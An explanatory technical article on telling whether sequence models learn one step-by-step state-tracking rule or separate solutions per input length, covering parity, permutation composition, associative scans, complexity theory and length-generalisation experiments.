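# How to tell whether a sequence model has learned one step-by-step rule or separate solutions for each input length

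## One rule for every length, or a separate solution for each

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of inputs, such as words, digits or moves in a game, and returns an answer or a likely next item. The language models behind chatbots are sequence models. Many of the tasks people give them involve state tracking, where each input changes something and the right answer depends on how things stand after the last change. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the examples of following a chess game from its moves, working out the result of a program, and remembering who holds which coin in a story.

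Suppose a model answers such questions correctly for every input of two to ten steps. It may have learned a rule for how a single step changes the state, which it applies once per step, or it may have learned nine separate solutions, one for each length. The model's outputs look the same in both cases until someone tests it on an input of eleven steps.

### States and transition rules

The state is whatever a solver must remember about the inputs so far in order to answer correctly. The transition rule turns the current state and the next input into the next state:

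$$s_t = \delta(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after that input, $\delta$ is the rule, and $s_0$ is the starting state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) bases its theory on the same equation, with slightly different notation.

Parity is the smallest useful example. The task is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones has an even or odd number of ones. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a light switch that a 1 flips and a 0 leaves alone. The whole transition rule fits in a four-entry table.

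| Current state | Next input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | odd |
| odd | 1 | even |

Starting from "even", the string 1011 takes the state to odd, odd, even and odd, so the answer is odd. The same four entries are enough to find the answer for a string of a million digits. A solver without the rule could instead store the answer for every string. Covering lengths 2 to 10 would take 2,044 entries (4 for length 2, 8 for length 3 and so on up to 1,024 for length 10), and none of them would give the answer for a string of length 11.

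Parity is a slightly unreliable test of whether a model has learned a step-by-step rule, because the order of the inputs does not matter. A model can count the ones in any order without updating the parity at each step. Composing permutations rules out this shortcut because their order generally matters. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, and $S_5$ is the set of all 120 permutations of five objects, together with the operation of doing one after another. The model reads a sequence of these permutations and must give the final order of the objects.

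*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives an example with five objects in the order ABCDE. Each digit of a permutation gives the new place of the object in that position, so 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects, which gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC. Applying the two permutations in the opposite order gives EBDAC. The state is the current arrangement, and the transition rule has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, one for each pair of arrangement and permutation. Storing the answer to every sequence of two to ten permutations would take about 6 × 10²⁰ entries.

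Versions of the task differ in the inputs they allow. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) allows only swaps between two of five holders of coloured balls. A series of swaps can still produce any permutation, and the restriction reduces the rule to 1,200 entries. $S_5$ is appealing because many other problems reduce to it. Li and colleagues cite an old result that simulating a finite automaton and evaluating a true-or-false expression both reduce to permuting five or more objects.

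### Three ways of processing a sequence

A recurrent neural network reads one input at a time. It keeps a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and at each step computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $g$ has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at every step. This equation has the same form as the transition rule, so a recurrent network can simulate any finite transition rule if $g$ is rich enough to represent $\delta$, as Liu and colleagues observe. The best-known example is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. State-space models are related but simpler. They compute the new hidden state by multiplying the old one by a matrix and adding a term for the input.

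A fixed-depth transformer takes in the whole sequence at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the stages. The network turns each token (an item of input) into a vector, usually adding a code for its position, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. In models that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier ones. The answer comes from the vector at the last position.

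Within one layer, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, but each layer has its own weights, a distinction Liu and colleagues emphasize. A six-layer transformer performs six rounds of computation whether the input has 5 tokens or 500. A transformer could in principle carry out the first transition in layer one, the second in layer two and so on, but it would need as many layers as input tokens and would have to learn the rule separately in each layer. Because the weights do not change with input length, if a transformer has a separate solution for each length, all of those solutions share one set of weights. The input length, or something that varies with it such as the position codes, determines which solution the transformer uses.

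A looped transformer restores some of the recurrence. It sends the sequence through a block of layers, then sends the output through the same block again, for as many passes as the designer chooses. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, write this as

$$h^{(t+1)} = B_\theta\big(\Phi(h^{(t)}, e)\big)$$

where $B_\theta$ is the repeated block, $e$ is the embedded input and $\Phi$ specifies how the input re-enters at each pass. In this equation $t$ counts passes. Longer inputs can have more passes without any new weights. It is tempting to read each pass as one step of the task, and Liang and colleagues warn against it: a pass updates every position simultaneously and need not match any single transition. Jung and colleagues, who give their looped model one pass per swap, make the same reservation about their own design.

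### What training reveals to the model

Training formats differ in how much of the state they show the model. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) compare three in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. Take the parity of the string 1011 as an example. Under outcome supervision, the model reads the string and learns only from the final answer, odd. In the chain-of-thought format, it reads the whole string and then writes the successive states: odd, odd, even, odd. In the aligned chain-of-thought format, it must give each of these states at the corresponding input token, such as "even" at the second 1.

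The last two formats contain the same labels but pose different problems for a transformer. When it writes a chain of thought, it can read the states it has already written, and it makes another pass through all its layers for each new state. It could therefore use a transition operator (a part of the network that carries out the transition rule and is reused at every step) to compute each state from the previous one. In the aligned format, it must compute each state from the raw inputs in a single pass. The aligned format is easier for a recurrent network because the labels match its hidden state as it evolves, whereas a chain of thought written after the input requires it to remember the entire input first.

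### The two hypotheses

Ebrahimi and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research posed the question in its present form. They ask whether a trained model develops length-specific heuristics, in effect "specialized circuits" for sequences of one length, or learns the inductive structure of the task, which implies "a transition operator that can be applied iteratively". They conclude that transformers mostly develop length-specific heuristics, while recurrent networks learn the inductive structure when given a suitable format.

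They inferred specialised circuits from counts of training examples, not by opening the networks and finding one circuit for length 7 and another for length 8. They compared the number of examples a model needs to learn all lengths together with the total for learning each length separately, a ratio they call the sharing factor. "Specialised circuit" is thus their explanation for a pattern in data requirements. It is plausible, but other methods have to confirm that the circuits exist.

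Liu and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2022 between networks that apply the single-step rule repeatedly and networks that use a shortcut, which computes the states correctly in far fewer sequential stages than there are inputs. They found that transformers learn shortcuts under ordinary training, and that the shortcuts do badly on unseen lengths. However, a network that uses a shortcut doesn't necessarily have a separate solution for each length. A six-layer transformer answering in one pass can't apply ten transitions at one per layer, so it must combine steps. Some ways of combining them use the same operation at every length, so they are neither a step-by-step rule nor a set of separate solutions.

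Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the gap between architectures to an "induction bias". The name plays on inductive bias, the usual term for whatever inclines a learning system towards some solutions over others, and on the induction step in a mathematical proof. A model has it when

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

In words, once the current hidden state $h_t$ is known, the earlier tokens add no information about the next token. A recurrent network satisfies this condition by construction because it can access the past only through its state, which also pushes it to fold in each input as it arrives. A transformer can look back over the full input at every step and compute the state from scratch, so nothing pushes it towards small, repeatable updates.

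A hidden state that stored the entire input verbatim would also satisfy the equation, and the network could still treat every length as a separate problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues rule out such a state by requiring $h_t$ to be a minimal sufficient statistic, which holds only what the prediction needs. For parity that is one bit. But no part of a recurrent architecture enforces minimality. Reusing weights at every step makes a transition operator easy to learn but doesn't guarantee that the network learns one. Their LSTM could learn parity at lengths 2 to 30 from as few as 54 examples with outcome supervision, but when they trained it on the largest set available and tested it at length 60, it scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance.

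### Why accuracy at trained lengths cannot decide

Correct answers on new strings of the trained lengths rule out the crudest alternative, a pure lookup table, which fails on any string it has not stored. A six-layer transformer trained by Ebrahimi and colleagues learned parity at lengths 2 to 10 from 549 of the 2,044 possible strings, about a quarter, and classified held-out strings correctly, so it was not just looking up stored answers.

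It could still have been computing something different at each length. An attention layer can average its inputs, which for parity yields the fraction of ones. At length 4 the odd strings have fractions of 1/4 and 3/4, and a fraction of 1/2 means even. At length 6 the odd strings have fractions of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so 1/2 now means odd. A network that reads parity off this fraction needs a separate list for each length. With the right list for length 4 it gets every string of length 4 right, including all those it never saw, because any two strings with equally many ones give the same fraction. No quantity of held-out data at lengths 2 to 10 will distinguish this network from one that flips a switch. (The example is not far-fetched. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can solve parity by letting attention add up the ones and the feed-forward network take the remainder.)

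Knowing a model's architecture is not enough to tell which kind of solution it has learned, either. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a two-layer transformer to sort lists of 16 numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All the copies they compared sorted random lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some copies were unaffected and the others fell to near-zero accuracy, so the copies had evidently learned at least two methods. The copies that relied on both attention layers also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, and the rest did not. Sorting is not state tracking in the sense used here, but in state tracking too, models with the same design, training data and scores can use different algorithms.

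### What depends on the answer

The most obvious difference is that a transition operator should keep working on inputs longer than those in training, at least until small errors build up, while a set of length-specific solutions contains none for those lengths. Jung and colleagues trained a looped and a fixed-depth transformer on 2 to 10 swaps, and both reached 100% on new examples in that range. On 11 to 19 swaps, the looped model got the complete arrangement right 90.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the fixed-depth model. But success on longer inputs is not conclusive evidence of a step-by-step rule. Liang and colleagues found looped transformers that gave correct answers on longer inputs without consistently representing the intermediate states, because the structure of the task allowed them to skip some.

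Whether a model learns one rule or separate solutions matters even if it will never see inputs longer than those in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that training on every expected length can require a lot of data, because a model that treats each length as a separate problem must see enough examples of each. With outcome supervision and a mixture of lengths up to 10, their LSTM needed 21 parity strings, while the transformer needed 549. With lengths up to 20, the LSTM needed 64, and the transformer failed to learn the task from the largest training set available.

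The distinction also matters for research into how models work internally. An explanation of how a network handles inputs of length 8 will probably hold at length 12 if the network reuses one operator. If the network has a specialised circuit for length 8, the explanation may be accurate but not apply to other lengths. Common methods do little to reveal this limit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that existing techniques for finding circuits treat a component as equally relevant at every position in the input, and so can miss mechanisms that vary by position. Mechanisms that vary with length present much the same problem.

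### Two meanings of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" for a part of a trained network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are components such as attention layers, or features the model represents, and the edges are the flow of information between them. In one common line of work, researchers choose a dataset that tests some ability and accept a circuit if it reproduces the model's performance on that dataset. A dataset with a single input length therefore tests a circuit only at that length. Ebrahimi and colleagues' "specialised circuits" are circuits in this sense.

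In complexity theory, a circuit is an abstract device made of logic gates that takes a fixed number of input bits, so a circuit for 8 bits cannot accept 9. Theorists therefore work with circuit families, which contain one circuit for each input length. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) stresses that this definition alone does not constrain how the circuits in a family relate to one another. Theorists add that constraint with a uniformity condition, which requires that a machine with tightly limited resources be able to describe the circuit for length $n$ when given $n$. Parity has a uniform family, in which each circuit is a chain that applies the same small group of gates once per additional bit.

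A theorem that gives a circuit for each input length applies even to the four-entry parity rule, so it is not evidence that a trained model has learned each length separately. The closest theoretical counterpart to the two hypotheses is the contrast between uniform and arbitrary circuit families, but the parallel is loose because a trained transformer is one finite set of weights.

### Probes and activation patching

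Li and colleagues concisely define two tools that are often used in this subject to look inside a network. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the current state, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present at that point in the network, though the network may not use it.

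Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those recorded from another input, and checks whether the output shifts towards the second input's answer. For parity, the researcher might take two strings that differ only in their first digit, copy the activations at some position from one run into the other, and see whether "even" changes to "odd". If it does, the answer depended on information in the copied activations.

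## Choosing a test task and listing the algorithms that could solve it

Some ways of combining steps fit neither hypothesis, so a tester who considers only those two can wrongly take failure on long inputs as a sign of specialised circuits, or success as a sign of a step-by-step rule. It is safer to start by listing the algorithms that could solve the task on the network being tested. The list depends heavily on the task, and some tasks allow so many good solutions that almost no result would show which one the model learned.

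### The sequential algorithm

The sequential algorithm applies the transition rule once per input, in order. An example again uses the five objects ABCDE, with eight permutations in the earlier notation, where each digit gives an object's new place.

| Step | Permutation | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42315 | DBCAE |
| 2 | 12534 | DBAEC |
| 3 | 21345 | BDAEC |
| 4 | 13245 | BADEC |
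| 5 | 23451 | CBADE |
| 6 | 12354 | CBAED |
| 7 | 15342 | CDAEB |
| 8 | 14325 | CEADB |

A recurrent network can continue this way for any number of inputs. In Li and colleagues' transformer version, which needs about one layer per input, each position keeps its own permutation until the layer where the previous position's state becomes available, then combines the two. The states therefore appear one layer at a time, from left to right.

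### The associative scan

Permutations can be grouped in any way when they are composed, as long as their order stays the same. Composing the first two, composing the next two and then composing the results gives the same answer as going one by one. An associative scan uses this property to compose neighbours in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on.

| Round | Inputs covered by each product | Products |
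|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 32514, 31245, 23541, 15324 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 21534, 53421 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 35142 |

The first product begins with a 3 because 42315 sends the first object to fourth place and 12534 sends the object in fourth place to third. The final product, 35142, sends A to third place, B to fifth, C to first, D to fourth and E to second. The resulting order is CEADB, as in the first table.

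The scan needs seven compositions but takes only three rounds, because compositions in the same round do not depend on one another. It computes the product for inputs 5 to 8 without using the arrangement after input 4.

In a transformer, every position can run its own scan at the same time. After layer $l$, each position holds the product of the last $2^l$ permutations ending there, or of all of them if there are fewer. Position 8 reads from position 7 in the first layer, position 6 in the second, and position 4 in the third. It never reads the arrangement after step 7, which position 7 computes only in the third layer. The sequential algorithm, by contrast, must compute the arrangement after step 7 before the one after step 8, and probing and patching can detect this difference.

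Scans also work when the transitions are not permutations. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton (a system with finitely many states and a fixed transition rule) using a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Their construction treats each input symbol as a function from the current state to the next and composes these functions in pairs. For parity, the two functions are "keep" and "flip". The width of the vectors must be proportional to the number of states, and the width of the feed-forward layers to the square of that number.

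The result is interesting because it requires only reasonable width, since crude shortcuts always exist when width is unlimited. For example, a network could process 100 permutations in ten layers of ten steps each, but unless it used the structure of the task, each layer would have to cover all 120¹⁰ combinations.

### Which hypothesis a scan counts for

A transformer with $L$ layers can run $L$ rounds, so its scan covers at most $2^L$ inputs, or 64 with six layers and 128 with seven. Given 65 permutations, the six-layer network computes the product of only the last 64.

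In a trained network the limit may be lower. Inputs of up to ten permutations require only four rounds, so training on them does not require the fifth and sixth layers to compose anything. Such a network might work up to length 16 and then fail, although its depth would allow 64. A fixed-depth transformer running the sequential algorithm would fail at even shorter lengths. A fixed-depth transformer should therefore fail on longer inputs whichever of these algorithms it runs, so the length at which accuracy drops is more informative than the drop itself.

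By the definitions used here, a scan is neither a transition operator nor a specialised circuit. It combines two blocks of inputs, while a transition operator combines the current state with one input. Unlike a specialised circuit, which works at one length, it uses the same composition rule at every length up to its limit. For most practical purposes it belongs with the general rules, because a network that has learned to compose permutations at length 5 has learned most of what it needs at length 8. However, it cannot keep going indefinitely. A looped transformer could partly overcome this limit, since each extra pass through a block that composes neighbours would double the length covered. It seems best to record a scan as a separate outcome, a general rule with a length limit.

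Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so even when the algorithm has only one composition rule, the network has several copies of it, which may differ in quality.

The choice of inputs can also favour one algorithm over another. When the inputs include all 120 permutations, the scan's composition table is the same size as the transition rule, so neither algorithm has a simpler rule to learn. When the inputs are only swaps, as in the experiments of Jung and colleagues, the transition rule has 1,200 entries, but a scan still has to compose products of swaps with each other, which takes several thousand entries. Using only swaps may therefore make a network more likely to learn the step-by-step algorithm.

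### Constant-depth parallel algorithms

Some tasks need neither steps nor rounds. For example, one layer can compute parity by counting the ones and taking the remainder after dividing by two, whether the input has ten digits or ten thousand.

A similar trick works for $S_3$, the six permutations of three objects, even though their order matters. Picture them as the ways of moving a triangle onto itself. Each is a turn by zero, one or two thirds of a circle, possibly followed by a flip. A flip reverses the effect of every later turn, so a clockwise turn after one flip counts as an anticlockwise one. The final position therefore depends on two sums:

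1. The number of flips before each turn, which determines whether the turn counts as positive or negative.
2. The total of the signed turns, keeping only the remainder after division by three.

The rest of the answer is whether the total number of flips is odd or even. A one-third turn, a flip and another one-third turn leave the triangle flipped but not turned, because the two turns cancel. A longer sequence makes the sums longer, but they can still run in parallel, in the same number of stages.

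Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of solution is common. They used a 1960s theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that an automaton can be broken into simple parts, roughly as a whole number can be broken into primes. For a large class called solvable automata, the parts are counters that wrap round and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. A transformer layer can handle either kind of part, and the number of parts that must be chained depends on the number of states, not on the length of the input.

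Individual tasks can have even shallower solutions. In a "gridworld", the state is a walker's position in a row of $n$ cells, and the inputs are "move left if possible" and "move right if possible". A two-layer network can solve this task for any $n$ and any input length by finding the last time the walker touched a wall and counting moves from there. The researchers examined a transformer trained on this task and found attention heads that picked out the most recent contact with each wall. Someone listing candidate algorithms without studying the task would probably miss this one, so the list has to come from the task itself.

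A network that finds parity by counting ones may use one solution for all lengths or a separate one for each. If it determines parity from the fraction of ones, it needs a separate list of answers for each length, while a network that uses the number of ones can use the same list at every length, since six is even whether the string has 10 symbols or 100. But the standard feed-forward layers in Liu and colleagues' construction cannot compute remainders for arbitrary numbers, so they must store an answer for each count up to the maximum length. There is no reason to expect a trained network to be right about counts that were missing from its training data.

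The researchers trained transformers on strings in which half the digits were ones on average, then changed that proportion in the test strings. As expected, the transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training. An LSTM's accuracy remained perfect. This check is useful because it can expose a counting solution without testing on longer inputs.

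Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on inputs of length 100. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on new inputs. Each network saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so it could not have memorised the answers. With at most 16 layers for 100 steps, it also could not have computed one transition per layer. These results are evidence that transformers learn shortcuts, but they do not show which ones, and the researchers do not claim that the networks used the algorithms in the paper's proofs. Training was also unstable, with accuracy sometimes declining as it continued.

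### Why three objects differ from five

The 19 automata included $S_5$, for which no constant-depth algorithm is known. The counting strategy relies on breaking a group down into counters, such as one for flips and one for turns in $S_3$. It fails on $S_5$ because $S_5$ contains the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, which does not break down in this way.

Complexity theorists describe the difference using two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a cut-off. NC¹ limits gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) recounts published analyses that place fixed-depth transformers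 in TC⁰, provided that the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width could do this at every length, every problem in NC¹ would therefore also be in TC⁰.

Most theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. The only unproved assumption in *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) is that the two classes are separate, and *Learning to Read Events* still treated this as a conjecture in November. Related problems that look much easier are open too. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), nobody has yet found an explicit function that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth two cannot compute. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural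 Networks* (2026) reports that at depth three, with weights of moderate size, the best proven lower bound on the number of gates is only about $n^{3/2}$.

This did not change with a major advance in November 2026, when Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

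The open problem matters less when testing a real model, because it concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit. A seven-layer scan handles 100 permutations of five objects whether or not the two classes are equal. $S_5$ is useful in practice because it rules out the known constant-depth algorithms, which makes any result easier to interpret.

Mixtures of algorithms are still possible. Li and colleagues describe one that starts by counting the odd permutations in the input, meaning those made from an odd number of swaps. If the count is odd, the final permutation is odd too; otherwise it is even. This rules out 60 of the 120 possible answers in a fixed number of layers, and a scan then determines which of the remaining 60 is correct. A model that used this algorithm would contain a counter and a composition rule, which could fail at different input lengths.

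### What a network pays for having no depth

A very shallow network can also compose a whole sequence at once if it is wide enough. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) calculated the required width in *Sequential Group Composition*. Their networks receive $k$ elements of a group, such as $k$ permutations, and must return the result of combining them in order. The simplest network has two layers and a fixed slot for each input, so it is specialised by design for sequences of length $k$.

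To combine all the elements in one go, the network has to multiply $k$ numbers together, but each of its neurons can only add numbers and raise the sum to a power. With two numbers the solution is a familiar identity:

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

With $k$ numbers, the same method uses one neuron for every combination of plus and minus signs, or $2^k$ neurons for each product. For addition that wraps round after reaching a fixed total, as on a clock with $|G|$ hours, the full construction needs a width of

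$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\left\lfloor \tfrac{|G|}{2} \right\rfloor$$

For a clock with ten hours, the formula gives 30 neurons for two inputs, 28,160 for ten and about 55 million for twenty. The researchers prove that networks of this type cannot avoid exponential growth in general, and the results of 2,205 training runs on clock addition fit the formula.

Marchetti and colleagues then took a small network that composes two elements and reused it. Feeding its output back in gives a recurrent network that runs the sequential algorithm in $k$ steps, with a width that does not depend on the length. Arranging copies in a tree gives a deep network that runs the scan in about $\log k$ layers. They constructed both networks by hand and did not prove that training would find either, although the recurrent networks they trained had weights with some of the structure that the construction predicts.

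This exponential growth in size is a reason to doubt that a modest network handles long inputs by multiplying everything together. It is a weaker argument against specialised circuits in general, because the growth comes from neurons that compute powers. The parity counter of Liu and colleagues also processes the whole string at once, but its width grows only in proportion to the length. A network too small for one kind of length-specific solution may therefore still be large enough for another.

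### Tasks that erase their own history

All the algorithms so far depend on the whole input. On some tasks a model can ignore most of it. Consider a state between 0 and 9 that changes according to

$$s \to (s \cdot x + 1) \bmod 10$$

where $x$ is the next input, a number from 1 to 9, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. An input of 2 turns any state into an odd number. An input of 5 turns any odd number into 6. So 2 followed by 5 always gives 6, whatever the state was before:

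$$5(2s+1)+1 = 10s+6 \equiv 6 \pmod{10}$$

This task is compressible, which means that later updates can erase differences between earlier states. For example, if a sequence of a thousand inputs ends with 2 and 5, the first 998 don't affect the result. If it ends with 2, 5 and 3, a model can start from 6, the state after the 5, and apply the 3 to get 9.

The 5 and the even number don't have to be adjacent. Once both have appeared, in either order, the state before them no longer affects the result. If the inputs are random, the last 20 contain both about 90% of the time, and the last 30 about 97% of the time. A model that used only the last 30 inputs and started from an arbitrary state would be right at least 97% of the time at length 100, and just as often at length 10,000. It would therefore pass a test of length generalisation while ignoring nearly all of a long sequence. It could even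 use a circuit specialised for inputs of length 30 and apply it to the end of every string.

Liang and Pan (2026) state in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* that, under the rule $s \to (s \cdot x + b) \bmod m$, an input $x$ keeps all states distinct only if it shares no factor greater than 1 with $m$. Otherwise it merges them in groups of size $\gcd(x, m)$. Modulo 10, an input of 2 merges the ten states in pairs, and an input of 5 merges them in groups of five. If $m$ is prime, no input from 1 to $m-1$ merges any states, so the answer continues to depend on the whole history.

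Their experiments suggest that this affects what models learn. They trained a small transformer to work through intermediate steps in a series of hidden vectors, without writing them out. The default modulus was 50, for which 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge states. On problems with two or three updates, the intermediate states appeared in the hidden vectors. On longer problems, generally only the last one or two states before the answer appeared. With the prime modulus 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even those states no longer appeared. Looped transformers can also exploit compressible tasks, which makes it harder to find a step-by-step process inside them.

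### Selecting the task

The properties of a task determine which algorithms the tester will have to tell apart.

| Task | Can an update erase differences between states? | Does the order of inputs matter? | Is there a constant-depth algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No | No | Yes |
| Gridworld | Yes, at the walls | Yes, at the walls | Yes |
| $s \to (s \cdot x + 1)$ mod 10, inputs 1–9 | Yes, if $x$ is even or 5 | Yes | Yes |
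| $s \to (s \cdot x + 1)$ mod 41, inputs 1–40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $S_3$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $S_5$ | No | Yes | None known |

First, updates must be bijective, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state under the same input. Otherwise, a model may succeed on long inputs by reading only the end of the string. Tasks with non-bijective updates are still useful for comparison. Liang and Pan designed a task for this purpose in which each input selects a function from a fixed library and the experimenter sets the share of functions that are bijective. Varying that share while keeping the format constant shows how much a model's success depends on updates that erase information about earlier states.

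The order of the inputs should also matter, because otherwise the model can solve the task by counting how often each input appears. $S_3$ and $S_5$ are a good pair to test because they have the same format and are both bijective and sensitive to order, but only $S_3$ has a known constant-depth algorithm. Parity is still a worthwhile first experiment if the test includes strings with unusual numbers of ones, because it takes little compute and the possible mistakes are easy to understand.

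A model asked for the complete arrangement of five objects must track 120 states, while a model asked only where object A ended up needs to track just five, because it can ignore the other objects. If no constant-depth algorithm can find the full arrangement, none can find A's position either, because running five copies of such an algorithm side by side, one for each object, would recover the full arrangement. But a probe for the full arrangement could find nothing in a model that was asked only about A and tracks it perfectly.

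Each input should be a single token if possible. A sentence such as "Ann and Bob swap balls" takes several tokens, and the model must work out its meaning before updating anything. *Learning to Read Events* separates reading events from composing them and reports that language models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty composing many. When sentences are unavoidable, testing the model on single events first will show how many of its errors come from reading. Length should then refer to the number of updates, not the number of tokens. Any layers used for reading are unavailable for composing, so the $2^L$ limit on a scan becomes a generous estimate.

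Finally, the tester must be able to compute the correct state after every input, because probing and patching both need it for comparison. A short program can do this for every task in the table. Showing the model these states during training is optional, but it can change the outcome. When Liu and colleagues hid a growing share of the intermediate states from models learning $S_5$ at length 100, the LSTM continued to do well, but the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution.

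## Testing on inputs longer than those in training

The obvious way to tell whether a model has learned one step-by-step rule or separate solutions for each length is to train it on short inputs and score it on longer ones. The test is simple to run, but the score is easy to misread because it also depends on factors such as the position codes and how the inputs are written.

### Running the test

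Testing begins with new examples at the trained lengths, scored separately for each length. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers learn a task at one fixed length fairly efficiently but need far more data to learn it at several lengths at once, so a model can have a high average score and still do poorly at some trained lengths. If a model already fails at length 9, which was in its training data, its failure at length 20 is little evidence that it learned a separate solution for each length.

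The longer inputs should cover several ranges, from just past the longest trained length to several times that length. Testing the same number of examples at each length makes it possible to plot accuracy by length. A single average hides how accuracy changes with length. For example, an average of one third over lengths 11 to 19 could mean that the model gets a third of the examples right at every length, or that it gets all of them right up to length 13 and none after that.

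Scores are only meaningful when compared with chance. If five people swap five coloured balls, a model that guesses which ball one person holds is right 20% of the time. Its chance of guessing the whole arrangement is 0.03% if it guesses separately for each person, 0.8% if it always picks a valid arrangement, and 1.7% if it also knows whether the number of swaps was odd. *PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists a transformer baseline that gets the full arrangement right 0.85% of the time after 256 moves, about the same as guessing a valid arrangement.

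Several training runs with different random seeds are essential, because runs that score about the same just past the trained lengths can diverge at longer ones. In one set of three looped transformers tested by Jung and colleagues, scores were 95.8% to 99.0% on 11–19 swaps but 10.8%, 17.8% and 29.4% on 20–40 swaps. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, five of six looped models scored at least 99.6% after 512 moves and the sixth scored 59.9%, so the mean of 93.2% does not represent any of the six.

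### Five balls and up to 80 swaps

The swap experiment by Jung and colleagues is a good template for the test. They trained models on 2–10 swaps among five holders of coloured balls, using only the final arrangement as the training signal. They compared the smaller looped transformer, which has a single block, with an ordinary seven-layer transformer. This was the closest available match in computation, using about 7% more on the training inputs. Both models were perfectly accurate at the trained lengths.

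The table gives the percentage of arrangements that were entirely correct, followed by the percentage of individual holders, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, one block, width 128 | 90.6 / 97.5 | 4.6 / 36.1 | 0.1 / 19.1 |
| Fixed depth, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1 / 53.9 | 0.0 / 20.2 | near chance |
| Looped, four blocks, width 256 | 99.4 / 99.9 | 35.1 / 66.1 | 0.2 / 22.0 |
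| Fixed depth, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 20.7 | near chance |

The two kinds of score together hint at the type of errors the models made. On 11–19 swaps, the small looped model got 9.4% of arrangements wrong, with about 1.3 wrong holders in each. One wrong swap would misplace at least two balls, so most of these errors must be of another kind, such as giving two holders the same colour. The seven-layer model's wrong arrangements had 3.2 wrong holders on average, not far from the four that guessing would produce.

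Despite the matched computation, the looped model has more depth as well as shared weights. On 30 swaps it makes 30 passes, while the ordinary transformer still has seven layers. Extra depth alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though. Wang and colleagues trained a looped model on up to 16 permutations, with a random number of passes. Even with the best number of passes for each length, it scored 55% at length 32 and fell to chance (20%) at length 64.

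How the swaps were encoded had an even larger effect than the architecture. Jung and colleagues tried two formats, one using a single token per swap and the other using several. They combined each with either no position codes or absolute ones, which give every place in the input its own fixed code. The table shows the percentage of arrangements that the small looped model got entirely right.

| Tokens per swap | Position codes | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
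|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| One | Absolute | 100 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Several | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several | Absolute | 100 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

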